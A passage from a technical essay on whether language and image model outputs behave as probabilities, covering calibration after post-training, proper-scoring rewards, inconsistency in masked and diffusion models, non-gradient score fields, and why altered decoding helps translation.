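Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, in effect applied the test to 45 models with between 7 million and 73 billion parameters. They left each model unchanged and fitted several kinds of correction, including a small neural network, to improve its next-token probabilities using only those probabilities as input. On text held back from the fitting, no correction lowered the loss by as much as 0.34%. They also measured calibration error directly for 23 of the models and found it was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. A better correction might lower the loss more, so the result doesn't prove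 that calibration is perfect. But even very small models did well, which fits the theory, since calibration requires much less than accurate prediction does.

Calibration on tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on answers, because a model can word the answer "Paris" in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models, which have only been pretrained, were almost always well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

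Their explanation uses the same idea of an easy improvement. A model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its responses agree could lower its loss by making the majority answer a little less likely. To do that token by token, the model needs an internal estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to reach that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

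Base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but well under 100% of the samples gave that answer, so the models were underconfident. In such cases, a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Training with a proper loss on tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that every quantity computed from those tokens is a good probability.

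Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often replaces cross-entropy with a loss or reward based on which responses people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization. That method makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and its loss isn't a proper scoring rule for the answers.

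*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
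|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7.

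These results support both sides. The outputs largely stopped being probabilities after training moved away from a proper loss, as the rival view predicts, but every model also became more accurate on this exam.

Less is known about the calibration of the leading commercial models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

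### Rewards that make confidence honest

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains why this trains the answer and not the probability. If a model chooses an answer with probability q, that answer is right 70% of the time, and the only alternative is right the other 30%, the expected reward is

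0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. This is one minus the absolute error from the first table, so the standard reward is an improper loss in another form.

To fix this, *SanSi* subtracts the model's probability for the chosen answer from the reward. The average reward is then 0.7 − q for the first answer and q − 0.7 for the second. Both are zero at q = 0.7, so on average nothing pushes the probability up or down. The average gradient is proportional to the gradient of the Brier score. In each of three pairs of runs, this form of reinforcement learning gave a lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training, with accuracy within a percentage point. The choice of reward therefore matters more for calibration than whether training uses reinforcement learning.

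Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write down both an answer and its confidence. They gave it the usual point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the usual reward, and the calibration error fell from 37% to 3%. The guarantee of calibration holds only for questions like those in training. On six other data sets, the calibration error was 21%, less than half the 46% under the usual reward, but the model was still far from calibrated.

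A proper score can still create bad incentives when the model chooses which answer it will be scored on. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty based on its stated confidence. With cross-entropy as the penalty, a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50%, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model does better by giving the wrong answer. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, and the wrong answer still scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version always favours the answer most likely to be right.

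Users can also correct stated confidences after training, but a low calibration error can be misleading. *BAS* (2026) reports that refitting confidences to observed accuracy on a set of hard factual questions typically cut the error from 60–90% to a few percent. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, stating the average accuracy for every question would also bring the error close to zero, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

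### Losses that train well without being proper

Engineers often use losses that aren't minimized at the true probability. The loss then determines how much we can infer about that probability from the outputs.

Label smoothing moves every target slightly toward uniform, similar to the 0.8 and 0.2 targets that Baum and Wilczek described. With smoothing of 0.1 and two classes, 1 becomes 0.95 and 0 becomes 0.05. If the true probability is 0.7, the best output is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Smoothing doesn't change the ranking, and a user who knows the amount of smoothing can recover 0.7 by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9. The loss is still cross-entropy, and the output is a correct probability for the altered labels.

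Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the network already gets right with high confidence. This helps object detectors, which would otherwise train mostly on empty background. The loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the output for the correct class. With two classes, γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.7, the output that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.58. That output is seriously underconfident, but it still rises with the true probability, so a formula can recover the true probability from it.

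Hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, discards more information about the probability. If the label y is 1 or −1 and the model's score is s, the loss is max(0, 1 − ys). When the true probability that y = 1 is 0.7, the average loss between s = −1 and s = 1 is 1 − 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 1. When the true probability is 0.9, the best score is also 1. Someone who saw only the ideal score would know which class is more likely but couldn't tell 70% from 90%. A classifier with ideal scores would still make the best possible decisions when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

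Scheduled sampling can change the ranking itself. It prepares a text generator for its own mistakes by sometimes replacing earlier words in a training example with the model's guesses, while keeping the original next word as the target. Suppose each example gives the weather and then whether the train was late, with the probabilities from the earlier rain-and-train table. After "rain", the true chance of "late" is 0.6. When the model's guess replaces the real weather, the guess has no connection to that day's train, so those examples teach the overall chance of "late", 0.32. If this happens half the time and the model guesses "rain" as often as it really rains, the loss is lowest when the model gives "late" a probability of 0.46 after "rain", the average of 0.6 and 0.32. "On time" then ranks first, even though "late" is more likely. Google researchers still used scheduled sampling in a winning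 entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition, so lowering an improper loss can evidently produce a useful system even when the loss has its minimum in the wrong place.

### Training as a reduction of inconsistency

Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives the rival view its most general form. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of conditional distributions, each with a weight for how much the modeller trusts it. Unlike the distributions in a belief network, they are allowed to contradict one another. To measure how badly they do, take any joint distribution μ over all the variables and add up

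weight × average Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ's conditional distribution to the stated one

over the whole collection. The inconsistency of the graph is the smallest total that any μ can achieve. It is zero if a single joint distribution agrees with everything.

Many standard losses are measures of inconsistency. In the first softmax example, the network's prediction and the observed category have an inconsistency of 1.41, the same as the cross-entropy. For a whole data set that the modeller trusts completely, the inconsistency is the average cross-entropy minus a constant that depends only on the data. If 70% of the labels are "yes", the inconsistency is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154 when the output is 0.9 and zero when the output is 0.7. Richardson derives squared error similarly by assuming bell-curve noise, and shows that common penalties on large weights correspond to prior beliefs about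 the weights.

On this account, training makes the network's predictions more consistent with the data. This is more informative than the infinite tree-shaped model, which exists even for random weights, because the inconsistency falls as the predictions improve. But the inconsistency equals the loss up to a constant, so the result can't explain why gradient descent succeeds in lowering it. A loss can also measure inconsistency without being proper. In the same framework, Richardson derives the negative logarithm of a classifier's accuracy, and accuracy is the same whether a correct answer came with 51% or 99% confidence.

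Training reduces only the contradictions that the loss includes. The earlier model gave four contradictory answers about rain and late trains, with an inconsistency of 0.034 when weighted equally. Ordinary cross-entropy compares each answer only with the data, so this contradiction can survive if the data don't settle the overall chance of a late train. A variational autoencoder learns to compress data and reconstruct it, and Richardson proves that its usual loss is the inconsistency among its parts and an observed example. Training it therefore does reduce contradictions inside the model.

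The rival view therefore better explains why base models' next-token probabilities match observed frequencies. Gradient descent would fit other numbers just as readily, and it does so when the loss is improper. A proper loss constrains only the outputs, so this doesn't weaken the case that hidden units needn't be meaningful. The gains from post-training are weaker evidence than they seem that outputs needn't be meaningful either. All six models in the table had already trained on vast amounts of text with cross-entropy, and post-training started from what they had learned. Their higher exam scores show that a language model can lose much of its calibration and remain useful, but they don't show that it could have become as capable without a proper loss.

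## Can a model generate well if its predictions fit no single distribution?

Because a proper loss compares each prediction only with the data, a network that learns to answer many overlapping questions can give answers that no joint distribution could produce. Masked language models, such as Google's BERT (2018), are the best-studied case. Some of the words in a text are hidden during training, and the network learns to predict each one from the visible words on both sides. GPT-style models learn only to predict each word from the words before it.

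### Four numbers where three would do

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the problem by counting free numbers. If a text has two words, each with two possible values, a joint distribution over the four possible texts has three free numbers, because the four probabilities must sum to one. A left-to-right model also has three: a probability for the first word, and a probability for the second word after each possible first word. Any three such probabilities define exactly one joint distribution, so the model is coherent in this sense even before training.

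Suppose a text has two words, each with two possible values. A masked model that hides one word at a time gives four probabilities, one for each word given each value of the other. If they come from a single joint distribution, any three determine the fourth, but the network can output any probability for it. In general, with V possible words and texts of length L, a joint distribution has Vᴸ − 1 free numbers, and the one-word predictions have L(Vᴸ − Vᴸ⁻¹). For a realistic vocabulary, the second figure is almost L times the first, even without counting the predictions the network can make when several words are hidden.

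The earlier table of rain and late trains shows what a disagreement looks like. A late train has a probability of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather, and if the train is late, the probability that it rained is 0.56. These three numbers force the probability of rain, given that the train is on time, to be 0.18. Suppose a masked model gives 0.3 instead. We can then ask how many times more probable a dry day with a punctual train is than a rainy day with a late one. Changing the weather first and then the train gives

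(0.44/0.56) × (0.8/0.2) = 3.1,

while changing the train first and then the weather gives

(0.4/0.6) × (0.7/0.3) = 1.6.

The two answers differ by a factor of 2, or 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. In a coherent model the difference is always zero.

### How large the disagreements are

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) call this comparison the rectangle test in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. They ran it on 300 random cases per model, replacing two words of a real passage with alternatives to which the model assigned high probability. Across five masked models, the average absolute log gap ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, so the two routes typically differed by a factor of about two. For GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the gap was exactly zero. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) had slightly larger gaps than the smaller ones, so there was no sign that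 adding parameters would close the gap.

Young and colleagues had found much the same in RoBERTa with a different test. For each of 7,431 sets of related word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", they compared one of the model's predictions with the value implied by the others. The average gap was about 0.8. They acknowledge that they chose the pairs in a somewhat unprincipled way, but the rectangle test gave a similar figure on cases chosen differently.

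Disagreements of this size can change a model's answer. UL2, a masked model with 20 billion parameters, can answer a multiple-choice question with only the answer hidden, or with the last few words of the question hidden too and then filled in before it answers. Either way, it has the same text when it chooses an answer. On the MMLU exam, two such versions of a question led UL2 to favour different answers 14% of the time on average. Young and colleagues combined up to ten versions by taking whichever answer had the highest probability under any of them, and this often raised accuracy. The conflicting predictions therefore contained useful information that no single one of them had.

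Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) tested a wider range of models in *CONTESTS*. They hid two neighbouring words and computed the probability of the pair in two orders, either predicting the left word first and then the right word with the left one visible, or the reverse. On Wikipedia text, all 18 models gave higher probabilities in one order than in the other by a statistically significant amount, as did 16 of the 18 on news articles published after their training.

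The statistical test has two weaknesses. It checks only for a lean toward one order, so a model with large gaps in both directions could pass. A model could also fail because of a very small lean, since most models were tested on tens of thousands of pairs. The masked models' typical lean was close to zero, although their gaps varied widely from pair to pair.

Eleven of the models were not BERT-style models, including Llama 2, which works from left to right. This does not contradict the counting argument, which covers only a single text read in one direction. Wagner and colleagues had to give Llama 2 a written instruction to fill in each blank, so the two orders used different prompts, and nothing in the architecture links predictions made after different prompts. Chat models can give contradictory probabilities for the same reason.

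Wagner and colleagues conclude that high performance does not necessarily depend on consistency, and that a perfectly consistent model can still predict badly. BERT's usual tasks, such as classifying a text or finding the names in it, never require a joint distribution over sentences, but generating text seems more likely to require one.

### Looking for the missing distribution

If no joint distribution matches a masked model exactly, one can look for the closest. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) does this for pairs of hidden words. It scores the results by perplexity, e raised to the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The table gives results for the smaller BERT model on neighbouring words in SNLI, a collection of short everyday sentences.

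| How the joint distribution is built | Perplexity, both words | Perplexity, one word given the other |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two hidden words as independent | 74.7 | 13.8 (BERT's own predictions) |
| Multiply the one-word predictions and rescale | 126.1 | 18.4 |
| Use a formula that is exact for compatible predictions | 589.0 | 17.7 |
| Find the closest compatible distribution | 21.6 | 13.3 |

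BERT's predictions are not compatible. The formula in the third row would recover the correct joint distribution if they were, and it does far worse than assuming independence. The method in the last row searches for the distribution whose one-word predictions have the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from BERT's.

Much of that method's success in the first column probably comes from no longer treating neighbouring words as independent. The second column is a better test of whether coherence helps, because BERT's own predictions don't make that assumption. Enforcing compatibility lowered perplexity slightly in all four comparisons on SNLI and raised it slightly in all four on a set of news summaries, so coherence made little difference to the quality of individual predictions. Enforcing it also required running BERT more than 28,000 times per example, and the same method is intractable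 for whole sentences.

Researchers deliberately used incompatible predictions long before BERT. In 2000, David Heckerman and colleagues introduced the dependency network, which trains a separate predictor for each variable given the others and doesn't force the predictors to agree. This is simpler than fitting one joint distribution. Torroba Hennigen and Kim treat a masked language model as a dependency network over words.

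A dependency network can generate samples by redrawing one variable at a time given the others, as in the Gibbs sampling that Neal used for belief networks. Even if the predictors are incompatible, the process converges to a single distribution, provided that it chooses variables at random and every value always has a probability above zero. However, that distribution doesn't match the predictors. In the rain-and-train example with the incorrect 0.3, trains are late on 56% of rainy days in the generated samples, although the predictor gives 60%.

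Sana and colleagues ran this process on BERT, and it often got stuck. In 30 runs of 10,000 steps, it fell into 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. One run spent 4,950 steps on a row of full stops. Another spent thousands of steps on a claim that in England "ornamental guacamole was made by filling wooden sauce jars with vegetables". A text is a trap when each of its words is far more probable than the alternatives given the rest. This can happen in a perfectly coherent model too, so the traps aren't evidence that incompatibility damages generation.

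### Writing in any order

Diffusion language models use masked prediction to generate text. Generation starts with every position hidden. At each step, the network predicts all the hidden words, and a separate rule determines which positions to reveal, for example those with the highest-confidence predictions. According to *From Interface to Inference* (2026), developers have scaled these models from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, and several companies have built industrial versions.

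Kim (2026) defines a measure of their inconsistency, called order curl, in *Path-Dependent Denoising*. Suppose two neighbouring words are hidden, and we want the probability that they are "red wine". The network gives "red" a probability of 0.5 and, once "red" is visible, gives "wine" 0.8. The pair then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In the other order, the network gives "wine" 0.6 and, once "wine" is visible, gives "red" 0.5, so the pair has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The order curl is the logarithm of the ratio,

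ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29.

Wagner and colleagues measured the same quantity for the words that actually occurred in their texts.

Curl can accumulate over a longer passage. Any order can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours, and Kim proves that the difference in log probability between two orders is the sum of the curls from those swaps. Reversing the order of ten words takes 45 swaps. If every swap contributed 0.29 in the same direction, the two orders would give probabilities that differed by a factor of about 420,000. If the directions were random, the typical factor would be about 7.

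Kim also proves that a perfectly trained model has no curl. If every prediction equals the true probability given the visible words, both products equal the true probability of the pair, so they equal each other. Curl therefore has to come from imperfections such as limited capacity, incomplete training or patterns of hidden words that training rarely covered, and not from the fact that people write and read language in one direction. The paper contains no broad measurements, so it doesn't establish how much curl current diffusion models have.

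A model with curl can still generate from a well-defined distribution. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that one trained network gives a different distribution under each rule for choosing which positions to reveal. In the example, the model produces "red wine" 40% of the time when it reveals the left word first, 30% when it reveals the right word first, and 35% when a coin flip decides the order. Under each rule, the probabilities of all possible pairs sum to one.

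A single run of the generator therefore never uses contradictory predictions together. If the rule is deterministic, one can compute a text's exact probability by replaying the process. At each step, one checks which positions the rule would reveal, fills in the true words, and adds the logarithms of their probabilities. Researchers had mostly relied on a looser bound that assumes a random order, although the leading open models don't reveal words at random.

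### Filling in several words at once

Diffusion models can save time by revealing several words in one step, but this introduces an error unrelated to curl. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the error with a data set of two equally common sentences, "He likes apple" and "I play tennis". When all three words are hidden, the correct prediction at each position gives each of the two possible words a probability of 50%. Drawing the three words independently produces eight equally likely combinations, and six of them, such as "I likes tennis", never occur in the data. Three-quarters of the output is therefore wrong, even though every prediction is correct and the curl is zero. Revealing one word at a time avoids this error because the first word determines the other two.

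Even a perfectly trained model makes this error. Kim's paper shows that its exact size is the total correlation of the hidden words, which is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their combined uncertainty. Here each of the three words has one bit of uncertainty and the whole sentence also has one bit, so the error is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Jin and colleagues describe a similar fault in LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The model can give "brain" a substantial probability at two neighbouring positions, and filling them in together can produce "brain brain".

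The order can also affect the text when a coherent model fills in one word at a time. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) considers 100 sequences that begin with one of four pairs:

| | B | B′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| A′ | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Choosing the most likely symbol at each position gives AB, although A′B is the most common pair. Revealing the symbols one at a time, and taking the most likely option each time, gives A′B in only one of the two orders. A generator that starts from the left picks A and then B. If it starts from the right, it picks B and then A′, because 35 of the 69 sequences with B have A′. The curl is zero because the predictions all come from one table. If the generator instead drew symbols at random according to their probabilities, it would produce each pair with the same frequency in either order. When two orders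 lead to different texts, the cause may therefore be how the generator chooses words rather than a contradiction in the network.

### How well these models write

Diffusion models have been less accurate than left-to-right models of the same size on ordinary text. Turok and colleagues compared LLaDA, a diffusion model, with Llama 3, a left-to-right model. Both have 8 billion parameters. LLaDA had higher perplexity, meaning worse predictions, on Wikipedia text (14.5 versus 7.9) and news (78.9 versus 41.3). The gap was much smaller on a third collection (36.0 versus 32.4). The models also differed in training data and compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

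A fairer comparison uses smaller models trained on the same data with the same compute. An earlier study had concluded that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues recalculated the figure using exact probabilities for left-to-right generation, and it fell to about 9. Part of the apparent disadvantage came from scoring the models under a random order that nobody would use. The remaining disadvantage is large, but incoherence need not be the cause, because learning to predict words from every possible set of visible words is also harder than learning to continue a text.

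The harder task can become an advantage when data is limited. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind with the same basic architecture. The table gives losses on unseen text for models trained on 100 million distinct tokens.

| | Diffusion | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, at the model size recommended for the compute | 10.65 | 7.07 |
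| Best result over many passes | 3.55 | 3.71 |
| Passes needed for the best result | 500 | 50 |

The left-to-right models began to overfit when they were trained on the same text too many times, while the diffusion models were still improving when training stopped. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the true advantage could be somewhat larger. With 500 million distinct tokens, the best diffusion model also scored higher on seven of nine tests of language ability. It answered 79% of science exam questions correctly, compared with 68% for the left-to-right model.

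Prabhudesai and colleagues then looked for the cause of the diffusion models' advantage. Hiding some input words or randomly switching off connections did not help the left-to-right models, but training them on the same text in several word orders did. With 16 orders, their loss came close to that of the diffusion models. So diffusion models do better on scarce data largely because they are trained to predict words in many orders. This training also makes contradictions possible, because the network makes more predictions than a single joint distribution can accommodate. The experiment shows that a training method that allows contradictions can produce a better model, though it doesn't suggest that the contradictions themselves help.

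The order of generation matters a lot in practice. In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA reveal one word at a time under different rules, two of which are compared in the table. Under the first, a filter kept LLaDA from filling the end of its answer with end-of-text markers too early.

| Task | Most confident first | Left to right |
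|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 27.2% | 37.0% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 28.1% | 36.6% |
| Sudoku, share of cells correct | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Trip planning | 10.4% | 6.7% |

Left-to-right generation works better for calculations written out in steps, while starting with the positions where the model is most confident works better for puzzles with no natural reading order. One of the mathematics problems, which shows why order matters in calculations, was to find the total cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. When LLaDA started with the positions it was most confident about, it wrote the results of the multiplications before the numbers being multiplied. It got 49 instead of 49.50 for the shorts, and a total of $242. When it had to wait until the numbers to be multiplied were visible, it reached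 the correct answer, $243.

This doesn't measure incoherence, because LLaDA always took the most likely word in these tests, and the table of As and Bs shows that this alone can make the result depend on the order. Kim's analysis offers a more direct explanation, which is that the best order gives the network the contexts in which it predicts most accurately. If a network predicts better from a complete beginning than from scattered words, left-to-right generation will do well even though the design allows any order. Berrayana and colleagues also tested a rule meant to reveal each word only after the words it depended on. When this rule beat the confidence-based ones on LLaDA, it had generally revealed the words from left to right.

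### Score fields that are not gradients

Image generators face a continuous version of the same problem. At each noise level, the output of an image diffusion model tells the sampler which way to move every pixel to make the picture more probable. If x is the noisy picture, D(x) is the average of the clean pictures that could have produced it, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

(D(x) − x)/σ²

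is exactly the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. Researchers call this gradient the score. For a pixel with a value of 0.9, a best guess of 0.4 and σ = 0.5, the score is −2, so the sampler should make the pixel darker.

The true score is a gradient by definition, but a network's estimate of it need not be. A smooth field can be a gradient only if, for every pair i and j, the effect of input value j on output i equals the effect of input value i on output j. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, which gives about 4.7 million equations per picture, and nothing in an ordinary network enforces them. As with order curl, a perfectly trained network would satisfy them all, and violations come from imperfect training.

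A field in two dimensions shows what a violation does. Let the true density be a standard bell curve centred at the origin, whose score is (−x, −y), and suppose that the network has learned

(−x − 0.2y, −y + 0.2x),

which adds a slow rotation. In a true score field, adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in log-density between its endpoints. Here, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing x first gives −0.8, while changing y first gives −1.2. The network's field therefore implies no consistent answer to how much less probable (1, 1) is than (0, 0).

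A sampler can still use this field to generate from exactly the right distribution. A common procedure repeatedly takes a small step along the field and adds a little random noise. The extra rotation moves points around circles centred on the origin, and the bell curve has the same density all the way around each circle. As many points therefore enter each region as leave it, so in the limit of small steps the rotation doesn't change the distribution. Other violations can distort it. For example, a rotation around a different centre would move points from more probable places to less probable ones.

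A designer can guarantee that the score is a true gradient by having the network output an energy and using the energy's negative gradient as the score. This takes more computation, because each prediction requires a backward pass through the network. In *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?* (2021), Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho compared this design with an unconstrained one and found that the two generated images about equally well.

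Chen-Hao Chao and colleagues later argued in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2023) that requiring an exact gradient can limit what a network can learn, but that ignoring this property can make samples worse. They therefore penalized violations in the training loss instead of ruling them out, and reported better results on several standard image datasets.

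Christian Horvat and Jean-Pascal Pfister showed in 2024 why such experiments could disagree. They split a learned field into a gradient and a remainder that, like the rotation around the origin, leaves the density unchanged. Sampling is exact if the gradient part equals the true score, whatever the remainder is, so the whole field doesn't have to be a gradient. Even if it is one, sampling can be wrong because the network may have learned the gradient of the wrong density.

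Some other uses benefit from a true gradient. Horvat and Pfister found this constraint desirable for working out the local structure of the data, such as how many independent ways a picture can vary. Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) used energies to combine several image models into one. Their sampler can propose a change to a picture, then accept or reject it by comparing the probabilities before and after. That comparison is unreliable with an unconstrained field because the result depends on the path between the two pictures, as in the rotation example.

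## Why do generators often do better when their probabilities are altered?

People who use text and image generators usually alter the probabilities the network learned before sampling, because the results are better. The most puzzling early example came from translation models. Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, then used it to translate 2,737 new sentences in several ways. The model is tiny by current standards, so its scores are now of historical interest.

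| Translation | BLEU | Average log₁₀ probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each word from the model's probabilities | 5.4 | −62.2 |
| Take the likeliest next word each time | 25.6 | −6.3 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 27.1 | −5.6 |
| Beam search, width 1,024 | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| Empty translation | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Human translation | 42.5 | −18.4 |

BLEU runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for being too short.

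Beam search looks for a probable sentence by keeping several unfinished candidates at once. With a width of 16, it extends each candidate by every possible next word, keeps the 16 most probable results, and repeats until the best candidate is complete. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word each time, starts with A and produces a sentence with probability 0.30. A beam of width 2 also keeps B and finds the sentence with probability 0.36.

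Sampling from the model and searching with a wider beam both did badly. If the model's probabilities were right, we would expect samples to resemble human translations and a wider beam to do at least as well as a narrow one. The model also typically assigned an empty translation about 10¹⁴ times the probability of a human one.

### Why the likeliest translation was often empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most probable translation of each sentence. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their search could abandon any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for a beam of width 10, which worked well only because it often missed the most probable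 translation.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct word. In the paper's German-to-English model without smoothing, the natural log probability of a reference translation averaged −0.40 per word. A 20-word translation therefore had a total of about −8.0, slightly higher than the empty translation's −8.9. With smoothing, the total was −10.2 for the 20-word translation and −9.4 for the empty one, so the empty translation was more probable.

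The other cause was that every sentence ended with the same marker. The marker was so common that the network gave it some probability even at the first position, where it never occurred in training. When Shi and colleagues used a different end marker for each sentence length, the share of empty outputs from a very wide beam fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

Cross-entropy hardly penalizes this error. A log₁₀ probability of −4.3 is about 0.00005, and removing it would lower the average loss per sentence by only about that amount. But when every good translation has an even lower probability, the error causes a search for the most likely sentence to return a bad translation.

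Smoothing may also explain much of the poor sampling score. Huang and Yuan trained their model with smoothing of 0.1, so an ideal network would assign about 10% of the probability to wrong words at every step. The chance of sampling a 25-word sentence with no wrong words would then be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

### Logits as utilities

Huang and Yuan concluded that the network is better understood as a utility function, which ranks possible next words by how desirable they are. Greedy decoding then needs no probabilistic explanation, because softmax preserves the order of the logits. We still need to explain why maximizing likelihood should teach the network a good ranking.

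Write Q(a) for the logit of word a, p(a) for its softmax output, and y for the correct word. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to any weight is

slope of Q(y) − sum over a of p(a) × slope of Q(a).

This resembles the slope of another quantity,

J = Q(y) − sum over a of p(a)Q(a),

which is the correct word's advantage over a word drawn at random from the softmax distribution. The two slopes differ because changing the weights also changes the p(a) in J. The difference is the covariance, across possible words, between a word's logit and the slope of that logit. Huang and Yuan therefore describe likelihood training as a perturbed form of supervised Q-learning, with the covariance as the perturbation. Unlike the Q-learning that mastered Atari games, it learns from examples of correct choices instead of rewards.

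Huang and Yuan tested how much the perturbation matters by multiplying it by values from −2 to 2. A multiplier of 1 gives ordinary training and 0 gives pure training on J. On two translation tasks and one summarization task, the learning curves were similar throughout, although learning was slower at first with a multiplier of 2. They also proved that if the logits can take any values, maximizing J makes the logit of the best acceptable word more than 1 higher than that of every unacceptable word.

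However, the curves measured only greedy decoding. The perturbation matters a great deal if someone wants probabilities. If the true probability of word a is P(a), the slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to its logit is P(a) − p(a), so training stops when the two are equal. For J the slope is

P(a) − p(a)(1 + Q(a) − Q̄),

where Q̄ is the average logit under the softmax distribution. Consider a word that is always correct. At the maximum of J, its softmax output is 0.78 if there is one alternative, and only 0.12 if the vocabulary has 37,000 entries. Greedy decoding still picks the right word, but sampling would usually pick a wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that greedy translation doesn't depend on correct softmax probabilities, but not that likelihood training fails to produce them.

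Setting the slope of J to zero gives another way to turn logits into probabilities, which Huang and Yuan call dual probabilities. It multiplies each softmax output by 1 + Q(a) − Q̄, limits the results to between 0 and 1, and rescales them to sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, have dual probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0. On the English-to-German task, dual probabilities raised the score for sampling from 5.4 to 20.0 and for the widest beam from 8.6 to 25.9. They also gave the empty translation zero probability for all but one sentence.

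But they gave a probability of zero to 2,614 of the 2,737 human translations, so they describe what translators write far worse than softmax does. The formula works more like a filter that favours the top words and removes the unlikely ones. The baseline for sampling also came from the model trained with label smoothing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the formula would improve an unsmoothed model.

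### A poor summary of a sound distribution

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) had already defended the probabilistic view, arguing that the learned distribution may be sound and that its single most likely sentence is a poor summary of it.

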